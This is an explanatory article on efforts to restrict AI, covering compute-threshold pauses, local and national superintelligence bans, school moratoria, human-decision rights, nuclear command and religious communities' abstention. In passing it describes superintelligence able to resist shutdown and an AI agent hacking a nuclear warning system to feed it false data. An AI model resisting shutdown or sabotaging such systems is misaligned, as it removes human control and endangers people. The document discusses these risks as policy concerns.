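
Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations, which is just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, so the pause applies. Users might barely notice the difference between the two models, but a regulator could use the company's records to tell them apart.

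The threshold is therefore clear but only loosely related to danger. Lawmakers would also have to keep lowering it as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations today will take 10^25 in three years, and a slightly more efficient version will be legal. The limit would also restrict a large weather-prediction model as strictly as one that hacks computers, unless the law exempted weather models.

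### Bans on a national or global scale

Bloomington's ordinance is the smallest of several proposals, which differ most in what would end them:

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who enforces it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomington's ordinance | Supplying superintelligence in the city | The city or the county prosecutor | A qualifying state law, or repeal |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Training with more than 10^25 operations | The federal government, with a new AI department | A working federal safety review |
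| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence that can resist shutdown | The federal government | A new act of Congress |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Left open | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Stop AI's proposal | A model as capable as GPT-4, or more than 10^25 operations | A new US agency, with other countries to follow | Nothing |

The Sanders–Casar bill has by far the strongest penalties, with up to 20 years in prison. In November, both the Senate version (S. 5493) and the House version (H.R. 10538) were still in committee. If the bill doesn't pass before a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. After Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona renewed the call for a pause, a federal regulator and a permanent ban. The plan had polled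 well in September, but President Trump could veto the bill.

Long prison terms make the definition problem worse. American courts can strike down a criminal law if people can't tell what it forbids, and a developer can't always know what a training run will produce. A cautious company might stop far short of superintelligence to avoid breaking the law. Raus predicts that a broad ban would stop the improvement of AI models altogether, which he considers a disaster because Chinese companies would carry on. A supporter of the ban could agree that models would stop improving and see that as a benefit.

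The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, avoids such problems by leaving out the details. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would not be lifted before there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. Because it is a statement of principle rather than a bill, it doesn't specify who would decide whether those conditions had been met.

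The statement seems to have influenced Bloomington, which cites it in its June resolution. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute was also among the expert witnesses whom Jensen thanked after the November vote. The repeal conditions in Rollo's draft look like the statement's two conditions with numbers attached. "Broad scientific consensus" became 99.9999 percent certainty, and "strong public buy-in" became 95 percent of registered voters. These numbers would have made the conditions impossible to meet, whereas people could argue about whether the statement's vaguer conditions had been met.

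Stop AI, a protest group that blocks entrances to AI companies, wants a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI. It argues that no experiment can show that such an AI will stay safe forever. Under its proposal, governments would have to destroy every existing model as capable as GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and track computer hardware the way they track materials for nuclear weapons. Members of a new federal agency would have to believe that controlling smarter-than-human AI is impossible, and an official who came to think otherwise would no longer be qualified for the job.

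The group expects better methods to make the 10^25 limit obsolete and wants to lower it to 10^12. It compares this with the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 teraflops, or 80 trillion operations per second. But that is a speed, while the limit is a total for the whole training run. Watson would have reached it in about an eightieth of a second. By the formula above, a tiny network with one million parameters could learn from only about 170,000 tokens. Stop AI says it wants to leave room for specialized tools, but this limit would rule out most of them, including many that read medical scans.

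Raus reports that in Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel, supported by the nonprofit ControlAI, proposed legislation similar to Sanders's.

### Nuclear-free zones

Rollo's hope that hundreds of cities can move a national government has a precedent. In November 1980 the city council of Manchester, England, declared the city a nuclear-free zone and asked the British government not to make or station nuclear weapons there. Well over a hundred British councils did the same within a few years, as did more than 150 American cities, towns and counties by the end of the decade.

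Many of the declarations were purely symbolic. The stricter American versions forbade companies to design, make or store nuclear weapons within the city limits, and some stopped the city from investing in weapons makers or buying from them. Takoma Park, Maryland, passed such a law in 1983. Nearly thirty years later, its public library needed a waiver to use new Hewlett-Packard computers because the company had links to the weapons industry.

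Bans on nuclear weapons work passed most easily in places where no one did that work. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the Draper Laboratory designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles, and people would have lost their jobs under a ban. Voters rejected one in 1983 by roughly 60 to 40 percent. Nobody in Bloomington makes superintelligence, so its council had an easier decision, although Thomson's worry about research jobs resembles the winning argument in Cambridge.

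In 1988, voters in Oakland, California, approved a broad measure that banned nuclear weapons work and restricted the transport of radioactive material. The federal government sued, and in 1990 a federal court struck the measure down because it interfered with national powers over defense and atomic energy. Oakland then passed a narrower law that mainly governs the city's own contracts and investments. Cities usually have more freedom over how they spend their money than over what companies do, which supports Cate's advice to Bloomington. Oakland's case is an inexact guide to a superintelligence ban, though, because Congress had regulated atomic energy since 1946 and has no comparable law on AI.

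British councils had more influence because the government needed them. In 1982 it planned a national civil defense exercise called Hard Rock, but so many councils refused to take part that ministers called it off. The government responded the following year with regulations that obliged councils to do civil defense work, which took away some of their discretion.

New Zealand comes closest to what Rollo wants. By the mid-1980s about two-thirds of its people lived in places that had declared themselves nuclear-free, and in 1987 Parliament made the whole country a nuclear-free zone, closing its ports to nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. Histories of the campaign give the local declarations some credit for showing politicians how popular the policy was. They also credit protests against visiting American warships, anger over French nuclear tests in the Pacific and a Labour government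 that already wanted the ban. The declarations helped that government act, but it's harder to show that they persuaded an unwilling one.

The zones did not lead to a federal ban in the United States. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* that public protest pushed governments toward arms control in the 1980s, but the zones were only a small part of that movement, which also included mass marches and the campaign to freeze the number of weapons.

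A council like Bloomington's that bans superintelligence today has less leverage than those British councils did, because no AI company needs its help to train a model. It would have to rely on persuasion, as New Zealand's towns did, starting with the state legislature, which stopped Bloomington from banning plastic bags.

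## Keeping AI out of classrooms, official decisions and nuclear command

Fred Cate advised Bloomington to regulate things the city controls, such as the software its police buy. Many school districts and governments already do something similar with use bans, which prohibit AI for a particular task but let people nearby use it for others.

Use bans differ in how much they leave to a person. A parole board, for example, could work under any of these rules:

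- AI is excluded altogether, so board members never see a score from a computer.
- AI may advise. The board sees the score and makes its own decision.
- AI may decide, but a person can overrule it. The software grants or refuses parole, and an official reverses the decisions she thinks are wrong.

The rules are less distinct in practice. If a board always follows the software's score, the score determines the decision, even though the rule allows it to be used only as advice.

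### Which decisions people want humans to make

Researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in late 2024. The survey also asked about decisions on parole, hiring, lending, college admission and who gets a medical procedure first. For each, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI decide unsupervised, and between 45 and 54 percent wanted no AI involved at all.

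More people wanted to exclude AI than to let it advise. For parole, 26 percent would let AI assist without making the final call. Fewer than 36 percent would let it either assist or decide, while at least 45 percent wanted it to have no role. Hiring was closer, with 34 percent willing to let AI assist.

The survey used an online nonprobability sample, which probably leans toward people who use and like AI. The 72 percent may therefore be too high, but the sample probably doesn't explain the opposition.

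People seem to trust AI more with facts than with judgments. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 47 percent trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, 32 percent to make unbiased decisions and 23 percent to make ethical ones. Gallup found in 2026 that Americans still thought AI performed worse than people on every task also included in its 2023 survey, though the share who thought so had fallen by five points for medical advice and seven for driving.

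If people object to AI in these decisions because it performs badly, their opposition should shrink as it improves. But a more accurate program won't sway someone who believes that a prisoner deserves to be judged by other people. These polls can't separate the two objections, but a pollster could by asking about software that had already proved more accurate than the parole board.

### The school moratoria

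On 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, announced moratoria on students' use of generative AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York had blocked it the next month, but that by August 2023 both were moving toward allowing it.

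The new rules differ in whom they cover:

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students covered | Nearly 600,000, from classes for two-year-olds through 8th grade (about age 13) | About 378,000, in all grades |
| What the rule bars | Software in which students use generative AI | Generative AI on district devices and accounts |
| Older students | Limited use in high school, but no companion chatbots | No use |
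| Teachers | May plan lessons with AI, but not grade with it | May use AI on district devices |
| Length | The 2026–27 school year | The 2026–27 school year |
| Recommendations due | April 2027 | By the end of the school year |

According to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026), up to 50,000 high school students may take part in trials of five approved programs under a teacher's supervision. The city also makes exceptions for career courses, students with disabilities and students learning English.

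In March, New York had proposed a much looser policy that left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. In June, Fordham (2026) reported that 29 City Council members had asked for an immediate pause. World Journal's *紐約師生反高中AI試點 籲擴大校園禁令* describes an October rally at which students and teachers asked the city to cancel the high school trials and extend the moratorium to those grades.

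In Los Angeles, senior administrators imposed the moratorium without a school board vote. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that board members learned of the moratorium at a committee meeting where parents had come to demand one. Previously, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after completing lessons on digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive.

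### Finding the AI and turning it off

A school that wants to exclude generative AI first has to identify which tools use it. Victor Lee, a Stanford professor quoted in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), points out that predictive text in a messaging program used to rely on older methods but now sometimes uses generative AI. A student who lets the program finish a sentence may therefore break the school's ban without knowing it.

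New York flagged 38 products, but Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) reports that several companies, including the maker of the translation tool Wordly, denied using the kind of AI the city had forbidden. City officials didn't explain how they decided which products met the definition. At the announcement, an adviser to the mayor listed Amira, a reading tutor used in more than 200 schools, among the products whose AI could be switched off. The Education Department later concluded that Amira couldn't work without AI and banned it outright.

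Other cases were simpler. Magma Math turned off its AI-generated hints two days after the announcement, and the city cleared it a month later. Companies have a good reason to cooperate, since the city won't buy software that breaks its rules.

Google has been harder to persuade. *Los Angeles schools block Google's AI features, consider dropping tech giant's products* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey) reports that in November the company promised to turn off its Gemini chatbot and its search tools by default in schools. Administrators could turn them back on, but Google would offer no version of search without AI, so a school that refused AI would lose Google Search too. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to offer schools search without AI.

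Both cities then found ways around this. Los Angeles used another company's filter to block the AI summaries that appear above search results. Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD blocks Google AI, despite tech giant's move to pressure schools* (2026) reports that board member Nick Melvoin didn't know whether the fix would last "a day, a week or indefinitely". New York had also blocked the features by 3 December, according to Chalkbeat's *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?* (2026), though some parents said their children could still reach them. Both districts are considering other search engines. Leaving Google altogether would be much harder because many schools also depend on its laptops and its system for handing out classwork.

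Neither city can stop students from using AI for homework. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the Los Angeles filter works on a personal device only while the student is signed in to a district account. A student can sign out and ask a chatbot to write her essay.

This gap also leads to an objection about fairness. In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026), Jean-Claude Brizard, head of the education nonprofit Digital Promise, says that children from richer families would learn to use AI anyway, while poor children would miss out. The objection is strongest if early practice with AI gives children a lasting advantage, but children with less access may be better off if that practice mainly teaches students to skip the work.

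### The evidence on learning

Mayor Zohran Mamdani defended New York's policy by saying he had seen no study showing that AI helped elementary or middle school students, except for research sponsored by companies that stood to profit (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

There is very little good research on AI in K-12 schools. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, covers more than 800 papers, of which reviewers judged only 20 to be high-quality studies of cause and effect. According to *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, the studies of students that met the standards for this kind of review came from colleges or from schools outside the United States. Evidence of harm to young American children is therefore also limited.

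*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high school students were assigned to practice math with an ordinary chatbot, with a chatbot designed to give hints instead of answers, or without AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised students' scores by 48 percent and the hinting one by 127 percent. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI. Students who had received hints did about as well as those who had practiced without AI.

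The result supports a warning from Heather Schwartz of the research organization RAND, who told the Los Angeles school board that AI does harm when it replaces a student's first attempt at the work. A January 2026 Brookings Institution report, covered in GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026), raises the same concern about students who let AI do their thinking.

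Google can point to the same experiment, since the chatbot that gave hints avoided the harm and the company is testing a similar "guided learning" tool. But the hints didn't improve exam results, even though practice scores more than doubled. Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the research, in which students often enjoy learning more with AI but don't learn more. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), however, notes that some studies have found gains from personalized AI tutors.

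The case for letting teachers use AI is somewhat stronger. Brookings' *3 reasons why going slow to go fast is the right approach* reports that AI can help inexperienced tutors teach better and argues for pausing students' use of AI while keeping tools that have been shown to support teaching.

New York plans to study its moratorium before deciding whether to extend it, but the city will struggle to learn much about its effect on younger students. The rule covers all of them at once, which leaves no comparison group in the city's own schools. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) also reports that officials had little hard data on how much AI schools were using beforehand. If reading scores rise in 2027, the moratorium will be only one possible reason, especially since the city limited screen time in the same year.

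The high school trials could provide better evidence. Schools have to apply, so a simple comparison would be between enthusiastic schools and the rest. The city could avoid this by choosing at random among the classes whose schools applied. It is still developing its evaluation plan.

### Rights to a human decision

New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* also forbids school staff to use AI for grading, monitoring behavior or deciding on students' placement, promotion or graduation. Such a rule is stronger than most laws that promise a human decision, because it excludes AI from the decision altogether.

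The best-known legal limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

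The right has three exceptions. A company may let software decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A bank may therefore be able to let software refuse thousands of loans and have an employee review only the cases where the applicant complains.

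Much also depends on the word "solely". Suppose a clerk approves 60 automated refusals an hour, giving each one a minute. A person has technically taken part in every decision, but she has hardly had time to read the files. European courts have closed some of this gap:

- In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court considered drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. It found that the human part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.
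- Later that year the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

People may defer to AI even when they have plenty of time to decide. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. All of them were free to overrule the suggestions, so the freedom to overrule AI provides limited protection on its own.

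California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions raises the same problem. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on automated management in 2025, partly because he thought it would burden businesses that used harmless tools. The ban prevents companies from firing workers without a manager's involvement, but software can still recommend whom to fire. A manager who accepts every recommendation may comply with the law unless courts or regulators require a real review. Because the ban covers only firing, it also doesn't help job applicants whom software has screened out.

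### Nuclear command

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but this was the first time the American and Chinese leaders had done so together.

The statement rules out letting AI launch nuclear weapons on its own authority, but it isn't a treaty and has no provision for inspections. Verifying compliance would be difficult in any case, because satellite images show missile silos but not what software does inside a command center. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, wasn't a party to the statement.

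The two leaders also didn't define human control, which leaves room for AI to advise. AI could analyze satellite data, warn of an attack and recommend a response, and a president might have only minutes to disagree.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's computerized early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected off clouds. People had full control of Soviet weapons that night, but they depended on a machine for information and on Petrov's willingness to doubt it. An officer might find it harder to doubt an AI system that had been right for ten years.

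Some strategists have argued for more automation. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin worried that faster weapons would leave American leaders too little time to respond, and suggested an automated system that could carry out a response chosen in advance. An enemy who is sure of retaliation has less reason to strike first. But nobody in Petrov's position could stop such a system if it mistook sunlight for missiles.

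A promise that a human will decide also doesn't protect the computers that inform the decision. An AI agent that broke into a warning system and fed it false data could influence the decision even if a human still made it.

### Zones with and without AI

Some writers want to decide where AI belongs across society as a whole instead of banning one use at a time. A 2023 essay in The Conversation proposes "AI-free sanctuaries", based on the churches and monasteries where persecuted people once found refuge. It mainly proposes an individual right to opt out of AI in sensitive areas such as health and education, without economic or social disadvantage, and always to have a human make the final decision. Public authorities would define the sensitive areas and the groups, such as children, who need more protection.

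The promise that people who opt out will not be disadvantaged would be hard to keep. If a hospital can read scans in an hour with AI but a radiologist working without it needs a week, patients who opt out will wait longer. To prevent this, the hospital could hire more radiologists, which everyone would pay for, or slow down the service for other patients.

In *AI Contextual Framework*, Xie (2025) sorts activities into three zones instead of giving each person a choice. In "adaptation zones", such as predicting when machines need repair, people may use AI widely. In "non-adaptation zones", such as psychotherapy and palliative care, AI must not replace human judgment. In "hybrid zones", such as medical diagnosis and educational assessment, AI may support people but not take over their decisions. New York's ban on grading with AI is therefore stricter than Xie's framework requires.

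Neither proposal has been tried across a whole society. Xie leaves to future work the questions of which institutions would draw the boundaries and how they would settle disputes. Political support can also fade. According to The Conversation, about a dozen American cities restricted police use of facial recognition between 2019 and 2021, but many began to back away from the restrictions in 2022 as people perceived a rise in crime.

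The boundaries are hardest to apply when someone uses AI in private. Suppose a doctor sees a patient with joint pain and a rash, then describes the symptoms to a chatbot on her own phone between appointments. The chatbot lists five possible diseases, including one she hadn't considered, and she orders a test for that disease.

Under Xie's framework this looks acceptable, because diagnosis is in a hybrid zone and the doctor made the decision. If the patient had opted out of AI under the sanctuary proposal, the doctor would have violated his right, but he would probably never find out. The hospital could block chatbots on its network, as Los Angeles does on its laptops, but she could still reach one through her phone's own connection.

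Suppose the patient is depressed and the doctor asks the chatbot what to say to him. The conversation is close to psychotherapy, where AI must not replace her judgment. Whether the chatbot replaced it depends on how much she thought about the answer before using it, which no inspector can observe. Nobody would object if she had taken the same sentence from a textbook or a colleague.

Unlike a doctor who consults a textbook, one who consults the chatbot may be sending a company details about her patient, and the mammography experiment suggests that she might accept a wrong answer too easily. But a strict ban could keep the patient from getting a correct diagnosis, and conscientious doctors are the most likely to obey it.

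A hospital could instead provide an approved chatbot that keeps patient data private and records each question, and require doctors to tell patients when they use it. In the Rutgers survey, which didn't cover doctors, 76 to 77 percent of respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people. Disclosure would let patients object, and the chatbot's records would be available to investigators if a diagnosis was wrong. Both safeguards would depend on doctors using the hospital's chatbot rather than one on their phones.

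## Communities that keep AI out of their own lives

Some religious communities practice communal abstention from AI, with rules that apply at home as well as at work. The best-documented cases are the Haredim, strictly observant Jews whom outsiders often call ultra-Orthodox, and the Amish, a North American Christian group wary of much modern technology. Secular people also refuse AI, but mostly as individuals.

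### Enforcing a rule without police

A rabbinic ban depends first on members accepting the rabbis' right to make it, because rabbis can't fine people or search their homes. Binyamin Chuta, an Israeli rabbi interviewed in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), says that even a rich and wise Haredi man does what his rabbi tells him. But this authority has limits, and Louis Keene, a reporter at the Jewish newspaper The Forward, says in *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) that even a strict rule doesn't matter if nobody follows it.

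Schools give rabbis more leverage over parents. Many Haredim are Hasidim, who belong to groups each led by a hereditary rabbi called a rebbe. Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023) cites a 2015 newspaper report that the schools of one such group, the Skver Hasidim of New York State, made parents accept a set of rules or risk their children's expulsion. One rule forbade cell phones without web filters. Parents who would otherwise quarrel with a rabbi may not want to risk a child's place at school.

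Communities also approve devices that let members make phone calls without breaking the rule. A "kosher" phone has either no web browser or a filtered connection. In Israel a committee of rabbis runs a telephone authority that blocks numbers, but the United States has no equivalent, according to Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction*. In The Yeshiva World's *Arrogance:” Shas Party Slams Justice Amit Over Remarks About Kosher Phones*, the Haredi party Shas claims credit for an Israeli law that protects the kosher phone system.

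Finally, people face consequences when others see them break the rule. Visitors notice a television in the living room, and fellow passengers notice a smartphone on the bus. Where parents arrange introductions for marriage, a family's reputation affects its children's prospects.

AI weakens this last form of enforcement because a person can call or text a chatbot from an approved phone, which looks like ordinary phone use. The rebbe of Satmar, one of the largest Hasidic groups, addressed the problem in an emergency broadcast in May 2026. Israel National News' *Satmar Rebbe warns* reports that he contrasted AI with computers and smartphones, which families could refuse to bring home. He told his followers that they had to report anyone they knew to have a connection to AI to the institution's administration, which would still depend on someone noticing the use.

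### From a blanket ban to a ban on conversation

The Skver religious court acted first, on 27 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Cooper (2025) reports in *Hasidic approaches to AI* that the court forbade AI in any form, including by telephone. The rabbis seem to have regarded AI as a kind of unfiltered internet, which leading rabbis had already prohibited, so they didn't need a new principle to ban it. The ruling applied to few people. The Forward describes the Skver as one group among many, based mainly in the village of New Square, where they make up most of the roughly 10,000 residents.

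Within days, a member of Chabad, a Hasidic movement much more open to new technology, had built a filtered chatbot called Kosher.Chat. It was supposed to refer questions of Jewish law to other sources, but Cooper found that it answered them anyway.

That June, 25 prominent rabbis, including heads of yeshivas (Jewish religious schools), issued a similar ban. Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it’s forbidden to use AI* (2023) reports that they forbade using chatbots by phone, text or computer, even when needed for business. They made parents and teachers responsible for children's obedience and said nothing could make AI permissible.

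In 2025 a committee of the Karlin-Stolin Hasidim set more flexible rules. Israel National News reports that adults may briefly use AI to get specific information they need, but not for entertainment, and must check the answer. The committee warned strongly against asking AI about Jewish law because it may invent sources. Teenagers may not use AI even with a parent beside them. If a teenager needs something from it, a parent has to ask and pass on a suitable answer.

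On 4 January 2026, more than a dozen leading rabbis met in Lakewood, New Jersey, a center of Haredi life, after learning that people could reach AI services from phones without internet access. They called for a day of prayer and fasting. According to Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*, people who could manage their daily duties without food were to fast all day and everyone else for half a day. Schools were to set firm limits on AI and promote phones and phone lines that block it.

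The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva* reports that the rabbis hadn't set a date for the fast by their second meeting that Thursday. Some of the site's readers complained that the rabbis didn't understand the technology. One suggested that the rabbis show they were serious by refusing donations from companies that use AI. Haredi Judaism has no central governing body, so the Lakewood decisions don't bind other groups, and Byron reports that some of those groups mocked the attempt.

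The Hasidim of Gur, a large group based in Israel, adopted a more precise rule in February. Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* describes an absolute ban on "dialogue" with AI, even for work and even with automated customer service. Members may use some tools that only produce an output, such as a picture, under the supervision of the group's technology center. A graphic designer could therefore make an illustration with AI but couldn't ask a chatbot what her client might like. The center will have to keep checking its approved tools, because software companies often add chatbots to existing programs.

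### Authority, toil and family

Lakewood Alerts calls open AI an "existential spiritual danger". The rabbis were worried about how talking to it would change people, not that it would kill everyone.

One concern is religious authority. A Haredi man with a question about Jewish law asks his rabbi, who gives him one answer. Chuta told Spiriton that AI instead presents several opinions, and that the man will choose the easiest. Chuta expects AI to make fewer mistakes in future, but says that even an AI that never made one would be "a rabbi that gives permission for everything".

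The Lakewood rabbis were also defending *ameilut*, or toil. The medieval commentator Rashi wrote that the essence of a Torah life was working hard at Torah study, and many Haredi men study far into adulthood. Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* quotes a Haredi leader who doesn't want AI to write a short Torah talk for his Sabbath table at the push of a button. He wants people to open the book, find a question and work out an answer, because he considers the process itself holy. He also believes that two Jews who study together connect the divine sparks in their souls, which a machine can't do. At the second Lakewood meeting, Rabbi Malkiel Kotler ruled that Torah learned through AI would not merit the usual blessing.

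Rabbi Gil Student makes a more cautious argument in a Rabbinical Alliance (2026) publication. He writes that Jews have tried and true ways to teach Torah and should change them slowly, if at all. This argument supports waiting to adopt AI rather than prohibiting it forever.

The third concern is family life. A rabbi who attended the Lakewood meeting told Keene that people who get used to a chatbot telling them what they want to hear will struggle to cope with friction at home. Chuta tells of a man whose wife hadn't spoken to him for four months because she was confiding in AI instead. The story reached Spiriton through a rabbi who opposes AI, and the couple may have had other problems. The leaders of Gur also complained that people had found a convenient new friend in AI and become addicted to talking to it.

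Many secular critics have similar worries. Anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene that professors make some of the same objections to AI in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, an American newspaper about universities. A teacher who wants students to write their own essays also values the work of writing over the finished essay.

These reasons differ from those for Bloomington's ban on superintelligence. If engineers proved that AI would always obey its operators, much of the case for that ban would disappear, but Chuta's objection to an error-free rabbi would remain. Better AI would make some of the problems the rabbis raise worse, since more people would trust its answers and enjoy its company.

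### How well the barrier has held

In April 2026 Spiriton, writing for the Israeli investigative news organization Shomrim, found that AI use was widespread among Israeli Haredim. She tested a public computer with the strictest level of filtering in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city. The filter had previously allowed little besides email and government websites. It now allowed conversations with AI about homosexuality, theologies without a supreme being, and service in the Israeli army, which most Haredi rabbis oppose. The AI told a user who claimed to be a yeshiva student that Jewish law required him to enlist.

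Chatbots are harder to filter than websites because somebody can check a website before a filter allows or blocks it, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time. The founder of Technology Awareness Group, an organization that filters devices for Haredim, admits that the group can't yet control AI effectively, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026).

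The same report covers an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University. Among her ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States, 94 percent used AI at least once a week and two-thirds asked it about Jewish law. The 94 percent figure can't be right for all American Haredim. Only 72 percent of American adults had ever used a major AI tool in the Rutgers-led survey of summer 2026, and it's implausible that a group whose rabbis ban AI uses it more than everyone else. Tsuria probably reached Haredim who were already comfortable online. Her survey still shows that some Haredim use AI regularly and ask it religious questions despite the bans.

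Work seems to put the most pressure on these communities to use AI. Two of Chuta's daughters, a graphic designer and an accountant, regularly use AI tools in their jobs. David, a 32-year-old Haredi man in Israel, told Spiriton that almost everyone in his very conservative community had internet access and used ChatGPT. He recalled a rabbi saying that AI would destroy the world but was already there. Several of David's friends had removed their stricter filters because the filters made AI much less useful for work.

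A stricter filter can therefore leave people less protected. Suppose an accountant's filter blocks pornography and also prevents AI from reading her clients' invoices. She needs AI to read them to keep her job, so she removes the filter, which also unblocks pornography. A weaker filter that allowed AI to read invoices would have kept out more of what the rabbis object to. Gur's exception for output-only tools could reduce the pressure to remove filters, but it won't help someone whose job requires asking AI follow-up questions.

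Some people pretend to obey the rules. In August 2026 Yitzchak Amit, the president of Israel's High Court, said that a very significant share of Haredim carried two phones, a kosher one for show and a smartphone to use. He was repeating what people say and cited no data. The commentator Suri Roth replied that he was generalizing from a joke and that many Haredim use WhatsApp on a filtered phone. Someone who carries a second phone for show still expects consequences for openly breaking the rule.

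### What happened with the internet

Haredi leaders have already tried and failed to ban the internet completely. In January 2000, 29 rabbis called it the greatest menace ever to face Jewish culture, as Rabbi Jacob J. Schacter recounts in the journal Sapir. In May 2012, some 40,000 men filled the New York Mets' baseball stadium to hear rabbis speak against the internet. Fader told Keene that the leaders originally wanted a total ban that year, but soon realized this was impossible and settled for filters. The rally also helped create an industry of kosher devices.

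By 2026 Haredi communities depended economically on the internet. Online trade let men do business anonymously and women work from home. Frieda Vizel, who gives tours of Hasidic neighborhoods in New York, had recently seen an advertisement in a Hasidic newspaper for an AI seminar.

Schacter argues, citing the history of printing, that a ban on AI will surely fail outside the Haredi community and perhaps inside it too. In 1529 the rabbis of Salonika forbade Jews to print anything without the permission of six rabbis, because printers had published inappropriate works. Printing flourished anyway and gave many more people access to religious books. Schacter would rather teach children to choose well among the uses of AI, as parents already teach them to choose friends and books.

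Some Haredi bans on technology have held. Keene reports that homes without television are the norm in Haredi communities and that flip phones are very common. Hardly anyone needs a television to earn a living, and a family can't easily hide one. AI is more like the internet, which more people need for work and can hide more easily, so a total ban will probably fail while some limits survive.

The rules on AI also seem to be changing faster than the rules on the internet did. Rabbis went from blanket bans in 2023 to Karlin-Stolin's conditions for adults in 2025, while the move from the internet ban of 2000 to the filtering that followed the rally took 12 years. But different groups issued these rulings, so they don't prove that any one community has softened. Gur's ban on dialogue came after Karlin-Stolin's rules and is stricter.

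### How the Amish choose their tools

The Amish live in church districts, which are usually small enough for members to worship in one home. Each district has its own rules, called the Ordnung, and its ministers don't assume that a new tool is either good or bad. Media scholar Lindsay Ems, who studied Amish communities for three years, found that they cared less about how a technology worked than about how it would affect the people around it. Her *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes how one settlement dealt with cell phones.

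About 100 construction crews left the settlement each day and needed to make calls from work. Many members already had cell phones, but several ministers feared that private texting would encourage affairs and that smartphones would give people access to pornography. Amish businesspeople had developed the "black-box phone", a landline telephone attached to a box that connects it to the cellular network and takes power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It can't send texts or open websites, and it's too bulky to carry. The whole crew shares it and can hear each call. The ministers hoped that members would accept it in place of their cell phones.

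Amish and other traditional communities have adapted other machines in a similar way:

- The Classic Word Processor, which a Mennonite designed in 2005, lets people write documents and invoices but has no internet connection, sound or games.
- A service called PcFreeMail lets a furniture maker receive his customers' emails by fax.

These adaptations deliberately make a tool less convenient. An AI tool adapted this way might be a shared workshop machine that drafts business letters on paper and can't hold a conversation. Gur's rule follows the same principle by letting members have something AI has made but not talk to the AI.

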